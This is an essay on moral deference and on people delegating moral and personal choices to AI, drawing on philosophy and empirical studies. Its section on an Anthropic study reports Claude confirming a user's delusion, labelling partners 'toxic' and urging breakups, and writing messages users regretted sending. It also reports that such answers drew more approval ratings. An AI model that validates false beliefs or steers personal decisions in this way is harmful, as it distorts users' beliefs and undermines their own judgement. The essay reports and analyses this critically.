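A man stops eating meat because his wife told him it was wrong. He knows everything she knows about farms and animals, and eating meat still seems fine to him, but he trusts her judgement over his own. Another man, while driving, turns left against his hunch because his wife has a better sense of direction. Hardly anyone would find the driver strange, but the vegetarian seems to have missed something.

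Both examples come from the philosopher Sarah McGrath, whom Pierson and Gibert interview in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast. The vegetarian is practising moral deference, which means accepting a moral conclusion on someone else's word. McGrath calls his deference pure because his wife has no relevant facts that he lacks. He just thinks she is better at moral judgement.

Impure moral deference is common and rarely bothers anyone. A student may believe a historian about which Nazi was the worst, because the historian knows what each of them did. Someone in a quarrel may ask a stranger which side is being unfair. In an example from *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, a teacher is afraid of marking an essay too harshly because the student who wrote it has disrupted his class all term, so he asks a colleague what grade it deserves.

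Pure moral deference may seem odd because there are no moral facts for an expert to know, though McGrath doubts this explanation. If calling abortion wrong were like booing the Yankees, it would make no sense to do it on someone else's advice. But what people find odd depends on what they believe about morality, and they argue about abortion as if there were a right answer.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* defends the simpler explanation that people are suspicious of anyone who defers to an equal. It would be just as odd to look out of a window with a friend and take her word for the weather. But the vegetarian's answer would disappoint his friends even if he had good reason to think his wife was wiser than he is.

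### Knowing that it is wrong and knowing why

In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) accepts that a vegetarian who takes his wife's word that eating meat is wrong may know that it is wrong, if she is right and he has good reason to trust her. But Hills thinks he lacks moral understanding, which is a grasp of why it is wrong.

She defines this grasp as a set of six abilities. Suppose the wife's reason is that farming makes animals suffer for the sake of a small pleasure. Someone who understood this could follow her explanation and give it in his own words. If he heard only about the suffering, he could conclude that eating the animals was wrong, and if he heard only that it was wrong, he could say why. He could also reason in both directions about a similar case, such as buying a fur coat. The vegetarian can only repeat the conclusion, and his wife can't give him these abilities by telling him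 she is right.

Understanding helps people make the next decision. The vegetarian lacks it, so he has to ask his wife again when he considers buying a fur coat. But having to ask again can't be the only problem with moral deference, because the driver also has to ask his wife again at the next junction, and nobody objects to that.

Hills therefore also appeals to the credit people deserve for what they do. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give their customers the right change, one out of duty and the other because honesty is good for business. Only the first deserves moral credit. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change because someone told her it was right. Her motives may be good, but she isn't responding to whatever makes it right, such as the fact that the money belongs to the customer. Hills thinks this shopkeeper does the right thing but her action has no moral worth.

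Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, objects that this makes the case against deference depend on how likely a person is to reach understanding. If you would probably never understand the ethics of torture, you would have little reason to think about torture for yourself. People with less education would have less reason than philosophers to think for themselves. Hills does say that some people should find someone who can tell them what to do, but she may not want education to determine who those people are.

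Knutzen's alternative begins from what people owe each other. We expect others to justify their moral views with reasons we can examine together. When the vegetarian's friends ask him why eating meat is wrong, he can tell them only that his wife is thoughtful and usually right. They may accept that as evidence, but it doesn't let them discuss animals with him, which is what they wanted to do. This explains their disappointment better than his lack of moral credit does.

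### Finding a moral expert

McGrath thinks that pure moral deference is no worse in principle than deference about physics. The difficulty is finding the right person to defer to. Anyone can check a weather app by going outside, or see which cobbler's shoes last. But Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, disagree on many moral questions, and there is no comparable way to check who is right. A person has to use her own moral judgement to choose between them.

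People with poor moral judgement are likely to pick advisers who share their mistakes. Someone with no sense of direction doesn't have this problem, because he can still notice which of his friends get lost.

The other signs of expertise don't help much either. There are no accredited moral experts. A degree in moral philosophy is perhaps the nearest thing to accreditation, but Dowding (2023) points out in *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority* that psychologists have found moral philosophers to be as prone to bias as other people. Governments and hospitals have ethics committees, but Dowding argues that these get their authority from the law and their technical knowledge. The committees also give reasons for their advice, and whoever asked for it remains responsible for the decision.

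McGrath considers this a difference of degree. If all moral theorists came to agree, for example, it might become much easier to tell who the experts were. Hills adds that a person only needs an adviser who is right about the question in front of her, and somebody with relevant experience and good sense may not be so hard to find.

The lack of an independent check is a good reason for caution, but not for preferring one's own opinion. If the vegetarian can't check his wife's moral judgement against the facts, he can't check his own either. As Hills notes, people who refuse to defer on moral questions usually think it is important to make up their own minds, and doubts about experts don't explain why.

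### The deciding vote

David Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, gives an example in which making up one's own mind could cost other people their lives. Dowding quotes it at length. Whenever a war breaks out in Israel, the narrator tends to think it justified, as most people around him do. A couple of weeks later he sees that it was wrong and feels ashamed. His colleague Alon sees that it is wrong on the first day. When another war begins, the narrator thinks it justified, but Alon, who has no facts the narrator lacks, says it is wrong. The narrator has the deciding vote on whether to fund it.

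Enoch answers that he should believe Alon and vote against the war. Other things being equal, people have a duty to keep the risk of wronging others as low as they can. If he votes on his own judgement when he knows that Alon's is more reliable, he exposes others to needless risk for the sake of his independence.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the two men disagreed at the start of ten earlier wars, and the narrator later came round to Alon's view of nine of them. He takes this to mean that Alon has a 90% chance of being right this time. If the war is unjust, funding it will wrongly kill 1,000 people. If it is just, refusing to fund it will leave 3,000 people to die undefended. Counting all these deaths alike, the expected number of wrongful deaths is

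voting for the war: 0.9 × 1,000 = 900

voting against it: 0.1 × 3,000 = 300

To justify following his own judgement, he would have to say that his independence was worth 600 other people's lives. 

The right vote also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If refusing to fund a just war would leave 10,000 people to die, voting against the war would lead to 1,000 deaths on average, and he should vote for it even though he believes Alon is probably right. Enoch's principle is about the risk to others, so it doesn't always require people to act on the expert's conclusion.

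Dowding agrees that the narrator should vote with Alon, but denies that he would be deferring to a moral expert. The narrator judges Alon by the opinions he reaches on his own once the patriotic mood has passed, so he is trusting Alon to stay calm and to predict what the narrator will think in a fortnight. That makes him more like the teacher who asks a colleague to grade the essay than like the vegetarian.

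This seems right about the example, and it means Enoch has not shown that anyone should defer to a person whose moral views they would never come to share. But it does not weaken the argument about risk, because deferring to Alon protects the people in the war zone equally well whether the narrator is relying on his wisdom or his calm.

Alon's record is also weaker evidence than it looks. The narrator supported all ten wars at first and Alon opposed them all, so someone who condemned every war without thinking would have the same record. To show that he can tell a just war from an unjust one, Alon would have to support some wars that the narrator still thinks are justified after reflection. Even so, the narrator can learn from the record that his early enthusiasm for a war is usually mistaken, which is enough reason to distrust it now.

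If the vote could wait two weeks, he could make up his own mind once he had calmed down. Knutzen thinks people should defer on moral questions only when a decision is urgent, and should otherwise suspend judgement and keep thinking.

Enoch agrees that there is something "fishy" about moral deference. His abstract, *Moral Deference*, traces this to the emotions that usually accompany moral judgements, which are about the particular thing that is good or bad. The narrator votes against the war because he wants to avoid doing wrong, whatever that turns out to be, but we would prefer him to be horrified by the bombing.

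### Learning, understanding and deserving credit

Much of the disagreement about moral deference comes from failing to distinguish three things a person might want. Hills discusses an example from the philosopher Karen Jones that helps separate them. Peter is firmly opposed to sexism but bad at spotting it unless it is blatant. Some women tell him that certain men who want to join their group are sexist. He can't see it, even when they explain.

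| What Peter might want | What it takes | Can he get it by believing the women? |
|---|---|---|
| To learn that the men are sexist | A true belief from people he has good reason to trust | Yes |
| To understand why they are | The ability to explain it and to recognise similar cases | Not usually, because it takes practice |
| To deserve credit for voting against them | Acting for the right reasons | Philosophers disagree |

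Jones thinks Peter should believe the women. Peter would then know something important and could act on it, even though he did not understand it.

Hills would say that Peter's vote was right but not morally worthy. Julia Markovits disagrees, and compares such cases to a patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommends it. The patient has a good reason to take it and acts for that reason. Hills replies that the doctor still has expertise the patient lacks, just as the women have moral expertise Peter lacks. Knutzen adds that someone can defer precisely because he cares about getting it right.

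Both sides may be correct, since people can earn credit for more than one thing. Peter deserves some credit for caring enough about sexism to listen to people who recognise it better than he does, and the women deserve credit for noticing it. If he had insisted on his own judgement and let the men in, he would have deserved blame, even though he had thought for himself.

Knutzen points out that keeping a moral belief on trust is usually worse than forming it that way. Someone can believe for twenty years what a friend told her about where arctic foxes live, and nobody will think less of her. But if the friend's word is still her only reason for believing that hunting them to extinction is wrong, she has neglected to learn why it is wrong. Peter can take the women's word tonight, but he ought to spend some of the next year learning to see what they saw.

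### Moral advice from AI

Chatbots now give moral advice and reasons for it, and many people ask one to judge a quarrel with their partner. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues report that Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than that of the New York Times column The Ethicist. These ratings show that people like the advice, but by McGrath's argument they can't show that it is right, because the raters had only their own moral judgement to go on.

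People also follow such advice, sometimes without realising it. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel and colleagues found that an early version of ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. Participants' judgements shifted towards whichever advice they read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most said they would have judged the same way without the advice.

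When researchers ask whether machines should make moral decisions, most people say no. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) cites research in which people objected to machines making such decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the results were good. Hüholt and Szech suspected that people might feel differently when they had to make the decision themselves.

Researchers gave 5,639 people a choice between a $5 donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which would pay for a mosquito net for one child, and a $7 donation to Helen Keller International, which would pay for vitamin A for seven children. Participants could decide for themselves or delegate the choice. Some could delegate to another participant, and others to an AI system they were told nothing more about. Those who delegated would never find out which charity got the money.

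Most participants in the first study were students, and some had to choose which of two donation vouchers to destroy. The second study used broader samples from Germany and the United States. Some of its participants made a hypothetical choice, and the researchers carried out about one in ten of the other participants' decisions.

| Share who delegated | To another participant | To an AI system |
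|---|---|---|
| Study 1: choosing which charity gets a donation | 4.5% | 17.7% |
| Study 1: choosing which voucher to destroy | 9.0% | 16.2% |
| Study 2: real donation | 15.9% | 29.7% |
| Study 2: hypothetical donation | 20.7% | 25.9% |

People were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the other participant in every version. When the donation was real, they delegated more to the AI and less to the other participant than when it was hypothetical. They don't seem to have delegated out of indifference, because those who found the decision very difficult were more likely to delegate than those who found it very easy (41.0% compared with 16.8% in the second study).

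Of those who delegated to the AI in the first study, 44% said they did so because it would make a better decision. Only 4% of those who delegated to a person gave this reason, but that group had only 27 people. The researchers had trained the AI on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, so people who expected a better decision from it were getting an imitation of those participants.

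Hüholt and Szech suggest that people talk themselves into trusting AI so that they can avoid a hard decision with a clear conscience. In the second study, participants rated AI's ability to make such decisions from 1 to 5. Those who could delegate to AI gave it 2.81 on average when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person gave it 2.47 in both cases. The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so the situation must have affected the ratings.

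But the effect is small, and there are other possible explanations. For example, people who are about to hand a real decision to an AI system may think harder about what it can do. Even the highest of these averages is below the middle of the scale, and at least 70% of people in every group kept the decision. The human delegate was also a stranger picked at random, so the experiment shows that many people prefer an unknown AI system to an unknown person, but not that they would prefer it to a friend whose judgement they respect.

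### Practical wisdom

The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman argue that leaving decisions to AI systems would be worrying even if the systems decided more fairly than most people. Aristotle used the word phronesis, or practical wisdom, for the ability to judge well what to do in particular circumstances. He thought people acquire it through practice, and that exercising it is part of living well, not just a means to good decisions. If AI systems took over decisions about whom to hire, who gets a loan or how to share scarce resources, people would lose both the practice that develops this ability and an activity that is part of a good life.

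Yang (2026), in *Against Moral Deference*, replies that this assumes people will leave such decisions to machines. Yang argues that even future systems that could choose their own ethical standards could not be responsible for what they did. On Yang's reading of Aristotle, responsible agents must be able to see what matters morally in a situation, which requires properly formed emotions such as pity and shame. Since people can't pass responsibility to such a system, they have a reason to keep deliberating. The system could help them by pointing out conflicts between values and proposing alternatives, so they might become wiser by working with it.

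Hüholt and Szech's results count against the first part of this reply. Their AI system could not bear responsibility either, yet people delegated to it more readily than to a human who could. People who delegated felt less responsible than those who didn't, and the difference was larger when the delegate was an AI. The experiment can't show whether delegating made them feel less responsible, but evidently people sometimes delegate a decision to a machine even though it can't be held responsible for it.

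The second part of Yang's reply is more promising. Someone who argues with a system about a difficult decision gets some practice in judgement, much as she would by talking to a thoughtful friend. But people can avoid the system's arguments. *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (Hüholt, 2026) describes two experiments, with 393 and 492 participants, in which people saw an AI system make a decision and could then read an explanation of it. Most chose to read it. Those who wanted to protect their existing views were less likely to, especially when the AI had disagreed with them and they had most to learn from the explanation.

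Neither side has much direct evidence. A single choice between two charities can't show what happens to someone's judgement after ten years of asking a chatbot. The effect probably depends on what people ask the chatbot for.

### Three ways to use a moral adviser

A head teacher has to decide whether to expel a fourteen-year-old who brought a knife to school. She could ask an adviser what she ought to consider, follow the adviser's verdict this once, or leave all such decisions to the adviser from now on.

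Almost everyone in the debate accepts that she may ask others what considerations bear on her decision. A colleague or a chatbot might ask whether the boy was carrying the knife because someone had threatened him, or remind her how she treated the last pupil who did this. Hills thinks a virtuous person will happily talk through moral problems, since this exercises her understanding. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that people can gain moral understanding from what others tell them when the exchange is cooperative.

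Much ordinary moral advice is like this. In an example from Paulina Sliwa, who defends relying on moral testimony, a couple ask their siblings whether it would be acceptable to have the richer parents pay more for the wedding. Dowding thinks such people mostly want to check that they haven't overlooked anything. If the head teacher uses a chatbot, she would do well to ask for the considerations on both sides before asking for its opinion, because Krügel's participants didn't notice how much the advice had influenced them.

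She may also follow someone else's verdict when she has to decide quickly and has good reason to distrust her own. Suppose the boy swore at her an hour ago, she is still furious, and the school needs a decision today. Her deputy is calm, and she has several times regretted overruling him. Enoch's argument applies here, because the boy and his classmates would suffer if she got it wrong. She should do what the deputy says, and later work out whether he was right and why, so that she needs him less next time.

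A chatbot won't be angry with the boy either, but she has no similar record for it. She could start one by describing old cases she has since thought through carefully and comparing its verdicts with her own. She should include some cases in which expulsion was right and some in which it was wrong. Otherwise, a chatbot that always recommends mercy might look wise.

Leaving every expulsion to an AI system is much harder to justify. She would get no more practice and could give the parents no reasons of her own. Knutzen warns that moral mistakes spread easily among people who defer, and if many schools used the same system, one mistaken view about punishment could reach all of them. Susienka's objection in *Bearing the Moral Weight* holds even if the system's verdicts are correct. She argues that when judges, doctors and others with a duty of care make a life-altering decision about someone,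 respect for that person requires a human who appreciates what is at stake to make and communicate the decision.

A boy whom the head teacher would have wrongly expelled might answer that he would prefer the right verdict from a machine to the wrong one from somebody who respected him. If the system treated far fewer pupils unjustly, Enoch's argument would support him. But to establish that it did, somebody would first have to use their own moral judgement to decide which expulsions had been unjust.

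## Personal choices and the practice of choosing

Raz accepted that deciding for oneself is sometimes more important than deciding well. Some choices, such as how to apologise to a friend, matter partly because of who makes them. People also get better at choosing with practice, so someone who hands over too many decisions may lose the ability to make them.

### Presents, apologies and partners

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon points out in *The Significance of Choice* (1988) that choosing is often just a way of getting what one wants. A diner picks his own meal because he knows his tastes better than the waiter. If a friend knew them better than he did, he would lose nothing by letting her order. But Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even if someone else could find one she would like more, because he wants the present to show how he feels about her.

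An apology is a clearer case, because a person who apologises shows that he understands what he did and regrets it. Condolences are similar. In February 2023, after a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University, an office at Vanderbilt University emailed its own students about looking after one another. A line at the bottom credited ChatGPT with the text. Students were upset, and the office apologised. There was nothing wrong with the advice, but the students had expected someone to take the trouble to write to them.

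People have long sent condolence cards with verses by a stranger, and few recipients mind. Likewise, a man who knows why he is sorry but writes badly can get help with the wording and still apologise. He can't delegate realising what he did wrong. If he tells a chatbot that his sister is angry and asks for something that will fix it, she will learn from his message that he wants the quarrel to end, but not that he understands why she is angry.

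*Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds people who build AI, extends this point to everything people owe to family, friends and communities. It argues that people can't leave these commitments to outside systems without losing what is essential to them. This seems too broad, because a son who hires a nurse for his mother may be doing exactly what he owes her if she needs a nurse's skill, even though he can't hire someone to visit her as her son.

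People can also delegate part of the choice of a partner, and parents, friends and dating apps have long helped with the search. But if a system could predict which of two men a woman would be happier with, and she married the one it picked only because it picked him, he might reasonably wonder whether she had chosen him.

There may also be no right answer for the system to find. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *Hard Choices* (2017) that sometimes neither option is better, yet the two are not equal. A person can then commit to one, and the commitment gives her a reason to prefer it. A system could tell the woman that she has a hard choice, but it can't commit for her.

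People in laboratory experiments paid to keep control even over gambles, so how much people will pay to keep a decision is a poor guide to which choices are personal in this way. A better sign is that someone else would have reason to mind on learning who really chose. Scanlon's wife might mind if his assistant had picked her present, but she would hardly care who picked the broadband. This test misses choices that mostly concern the person alone, such as what to believe about God.

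### Choice engines

Most choices are less personal than these, and people often make them badly. Sunstein (2025), in *Brave new world?*, argues that AI could help through "choice engines", which ask people about themselves and their preferences and then recommend something. A shopper might say that she wants a laptop that costs under $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours, and get a short list. When Sunstein told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, it suggested eight breeds that almost perfectly matched his tastes. (He also lists romantic partners among the things a choice engine could help people choose.)

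Choice engines are attractive because they can treat different people differently. Calorie labels, for example, seem to have more effect on people with good self-control than on the people they are meant to help, who may only feel ashamed. A choice engine could leave the first group alone. It could also correct for present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits. Many people would refuse to pay $800 extra for a car that would save them $8,000 in fuel over ten years. An AI system could point out the saving, though Sunstein warns that such systems may have biases too.

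Choice engines can be more or less paternalistic. One might only list suitable pension plans. Another might make people click through several warnings before they could pick a plan with high fees, and a third might block that plan. Sunstein wants people to keep a great deal of freedom to refuse the advice, and he wants legal safeguards against engines that exploit their users.

In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) places choice engines in the liberal tradition of John Stuart Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek. Both defended freedom of choice partly on the grounds that people know more about their own lives than any outsider does. An engine that adds to people's knowledge and leaves them free to ignore its advice seems to fit that tradition well.

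### Mill's other argument

The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that this defence of freedom gets weaker as AI improves. If people should choose for themselves because they know their own lives best, there is less reason to let them once a system's records of their medical history and spending are better than their own memory.

But Mill also argued in *On Liberty* that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and that these powers, "like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used". Someone who merely follows custom gets no practice. Mill accepted that such a person might stay on a good path and out of harm's way, but asked what he would be worth as a human being. Sunstein himself has written that the words of *On Liberty* are about knowledge "but the music is romantic". The Cosmos Institute thinks he considers only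 the argument about knowledge.

A woman who accepts a choice engine's recommendation may get a better car than she would have found alone. Sunstein would count this as a gain. The Cosmos Institute points out that she may not have weighed price against safety or worked out what she wanted from a car, which would leave her no better prepared for her next decision.

The essay also objects that a choice engine has to decide what counts as a mistake. Suppose a man wants a sports car that will cost him thousands more in fuel. The engine could attribute this to present bias and steer him away, or to a love of driving and help him find a good one. If he accepts its interpretation and it learns from his acceptance, his wishes and its recommendations will gradually converge. He may feel that he is becoming more rational when he is only becoming more like the engine's model of him. The Cosmos Institute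 calls this "constitutional drift".

The strength of these objections depends on how the engine works. The woman who specified a laptop's price, weight and battery life had already done much of the evaluation. An engine could also ask the man whether he loves driving or just hadn't thought about fuel, and he might learn something about himself by answering. The objections are much stronger against an engine that infers what people want from their past behaviour without ever asking them.

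### One delegation or thousands

The Cosmos Institute accepts that following one recommendation has a "trivial" effect, and says the harm comes from following them for every significant choice over a decade. This seems right, so Mill's argument gives people a reason to make enough decisions themselves but rarely a reason to make any particular one, just as missing one run doesn't make anyone unfit. Personal choices are different, because a man who lets a chatbot apologise for him has lost something even if he never does it again.

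Someone who wants to keep in practice should therefore ask which decisions she would learn from. She may buy only half a dozen cars in her life, years apart, so each purchase teaches her little about the next. A patient who chooses a treatment for prostate cancer will probably never face that choice again. A manager who assigns work every week and sees how it turns out can learn much more from her decisions. Unfortunately, people also save the most time by delegating the decisions they make often.

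The essay overlooks that delegation can also free time to practice choosing. A woman who lets a choice engine pick her insurance may spend the evening deciding whether to change careers. She would probably get more from that than from comparing policies.

The argument is strongest for teenagers, who have not yet developed the judgement that adults risk losing. It also applies to anyone who has to oversee a delegate. The Cosmos Institute warns that people who have deferred to a good engine for years will find it hard to notice if it starts working against them.

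Because each delegation does almost no harm by itself, people can always find a good reason for the next one. A rule can help, as it does with smoking. For example, a couple might decide to always settle questions about their children themselves, even when a chatbot would be quicker.

### Losing a skill

Someone who relies on AI for years might lose skills or lose touch with her own values. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) treats these as separate threats to autonomy.

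Some lost skills may not matter. A programmer who can no longer write code alone may be better off if he writes better code with AI. Few people regret that calculators have made them worse at mental arithmetic. But calculators are very reliable, and their serious failures are easy to spot. People who have to catch an AI system's mistakes in high-stakes work still need to be able to do the work themselves.

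There is fairly good evidence that AI can stop people from learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), cited by the Cosmos Institute, reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. Another group, whose chatbot gave hints and withheld the answers, did even better in practice and no worse on the exam than students who had practised without a chatbot.

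Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who had AI help averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who didn't. Programmers who asked the AI to explain things generally did better than those who just had it write the code.

Evidence that people lose skills they already have is harder to get, because the loss takes longer to appear. Some of the best comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), which studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards.

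This is a large drop for doctors who had used the system for only a few months. But the researchers didn't assign patients to the two periods at random, and the doctors found growths in only about 25% of patients even when they used AI. That suggests something else had changed too, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload.

Researchers can score all of these skills against right answers. Mill was at least as concerned with the ability to tell what is worth wanting, and exams and quizzes can't show whether someone has lost that ability.

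### Losing one's own values

Buijsman and colleagues worry more about values than about skills. A doctor can find out whether she has got worse at reading scans by reading some without AI, and then practise if she has. But if her values have changed, she will judge the change by her new values. Buijsman and colleagues propose that a change in a person's values can be authentic only if she can become aware of it and consider whether it fits her deepest commitments.

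In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote short posts on whether social media is good for society. Some had help from an AI model that the researchers had slanted for or against social media. Their posts tended to lean the model's way, and so did the opinions they later gave the researchers. Only 10% noticed the slant when it matched their existing views, compared with 30% when it contradicted them.

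In another 2023 study, Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute had people classify medical images with a biased AI system. The participants kept making more errors after the researchers took the system away.

AI can change people's opinions and habits of judgement without their noticing, but there is much less evidence that it changes their values. An opinion about social media is not a deep commitment, and neither experiment followed people for long. People also pick up opinions from friends and newspapers without noticing. AI may be more worrying because so many people use the same few systems and may assume that a tool has no opinions.

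Buijsman and colleagues recommend "positive friction", meaning small interruptions that make users stop and think about what they want. They also suggest giving people and AI systems separate parts of a job, so that people keep practising. They acknowledge that researchers still need to test how well friction works.

### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of these problems in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week of December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger version rated and summarised the rest.

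They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that his beliefs are false, his value judgements don't reflect his own values, or his actions don't fit those values. Since a conversation rarely reveals what someone's values are, they mostly rated the potential for each kind of distortion, from none to severe. For actions, asking "should I send this now?" rates as mild, regularly handing over significant decisions as moderate, and handing over many decisions in many parts of life as severe.

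The table gives the rates from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| Potential for distorted | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user leaves most decisions to Claude | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

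Severe cases were rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind (about 9.5% in Anthropic's chart). The rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. Rates were higher among users who were in distress, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability.

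Users usually asked Claude for what it gave them, and they rarely objected. In some conversations about romance, they asked "what should I say" dozens of times and accepted complete messages from Claude, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. In others, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "manipulative" and told the user to leave.

In one group of about 50 cases, people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached to a romantic interest, a relative or a former partner. Many then told Claude that they regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Overall, about one conversation in 5,600 contained signs that a user had acted against their own values in this way, and about one in 2,100 contained signs that a user had taken on a false belief.

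Regret alone doesn't prove that an action conflicted with someone's values. People also regret messages they wrote themselves, especially if the other person blocks them. The complaint "It wasn't me" is better evidence because it is about the message itself and not just the outcome. These users seem to have realized too late that they had delegated something personal.

### Approval, trends and limits

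Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had given Claude's answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of thumbs up than average. When there were signs that a user had actually acted against his values or made a value judgement that wasn't his own, the share fell well below average. But it stayed above average when users seemed to have taken on false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

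A company that trained its AI on such ratings might therefore encourage the behaviour that some users later regret. The researchers also used 360 invented prompts to test a model that scores Claude's answers during training. On average, it neither favoured nor discouraged disempowering answers.

Moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain all of the increase. The rise came at about the time Anthropic released two new models, but it was gradual. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the people who gave ratings may have changed. For example, as Claude made fewer simple errors, fewer people may have rated it for them, so a larger share of the ratings would have come from personal conversations.

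The study has other limits. It covers only one company's chatbot, and the models it examined have since been replaced. The ratings matched human ratings to within one level more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A single conversation also shows little of a person's life. Someone who asks Claude to write every message to her landlord may write to her friends herself. But many people who regret following Claude's advice will never return to tell it, so the researchers think they probably undercounted actual harm.

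Above all, the ratings measure the potential for harm, not harm itself. Sharma and colleagues say that neither deference nor losing a skill a person no longer needs, such as navigating by the stars, is disempowering in itself. They compare Claude to a doctor, who has great power over what patients believe and do but may use it as the patients would want. Arthur knew why he wanted someone else to choose his treatment, but his conversations might still have been rated moderate if he had regularly delegated such decisions to Claude. The ratings identify conversations in which people hand over a lot, and some of those people have good reasons.

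### What people want to keep

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task. Each person rated nine of the study's 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, on a scale from 0 (none of it) to 4 (the entire task).

People were most willing to delegate travel (2.40 on average) and communication (2.37), and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support (1.51). For mental health, 32% wanted the AI to do nothing, compared with 10% for travel. An average can't show whether people would delegate a message that mattered to them, so the high score for communication doesn't necessarily conflict with the regretted messages.

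Trust in the AI was the best predictor of wanting to delegate. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, went with a 0.47 increase in how much people wanted to delegate. People who worried that their lives would become less exciting or fulfilling wanted to delegate slightly less, by 0.08 for each point of worry.

How much a task affected people's identity made no clear difference. This does not necessarily count against the idea that people want to keep choices that express who they are, because the question asked how far the task's results affected their "long-term well-being or identity". A man may think it important to pick an anniversary present himself even if his assistant would pick the same one.

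Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted some help how the AI should give it. In about 48% of the usable answers, people wanted the AI to carry out the task, and in 66% they wanted it to assist or work alongside them. Many wanted both. The researchers conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they keep the final say, but only 8.8% of answers explicitly mentioned reviewing, approving or overriding what the AI did. The other participants may have taken this for granted or not thought about it. Participants were considering imaginary systems, and most already liked AI.

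### Endorsing reliance on reflection

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, treats reliance on Claude as acceptable when users would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can supply it. If she has said that she wants to improve her skills, Claude should respond differently.

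This test usefully lets people differ, since one person may want to plan every holiday herself and another may be delighted never to plan one again. It also allows for people who like something now but would disapprove of it on reflection. A thumbs up is therefore weak evidence that reliance passes the test, as the users with false beliefs show.

A harder problem is that reliance may change the values people use to judge it. Suppose a woman starts asking a chatbot how to answer difficult messages from her friends, and two years later she asks it about nearly all their messages. She used to think friends should be frank with each other, but now she thinks they should mainly be pleasant and reply promptly. On reflection, she endorses her reliance completely, though her earlier self would have been appalled.

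The earlier self should not decide every such case, because people often come to value things they once dismissed, as a student may come to love poetry that bored him at school. But if only the present self counts, any influence that is thorough enough passes the test. Frankfurt's account of what makes a desire one's own had the same weakness. Christman's test is instead whether she would accept how her values changed if she knew the whole story. That is better, but she would still be judging the change by values the chatbot helped to form.

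She can make the test more reliable by getting some distance from the chatbot. Before she starts to rely on it, she could write down what she wants to keep doing herself. Later, she could answer her own messages for a month and then decide whether to go back to using it, though in the first week she may only learn that breaking a habit is unpleasant. She could also ask an old friend whether her messages still sound like her. Anthropic shouldn't be the only judge, since it earns money when people use Claude.

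If she still disagrees with her earlier self after all this, it matters whether she has lost a skill as well as changed her mind. Ulysses had good reason to prefer his earlier judgement because he knew the song would impair his later judgement. If she can still write a frank letter to a friend but prefers not to, she has simply changed her mind, whereas losing the ability would make it hard for her to judge whether she is missing anything.

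## Answering for a delegated decision

Arthur could leave his treatment to his urologist just because he hates making decisions, and nobody else had grounds to complain. But a judge who hates sentencing can't leave it to her clerk, because the defendant would serve a sentence chosen by someone he never agreed to and nobody had appointed to sentence him.

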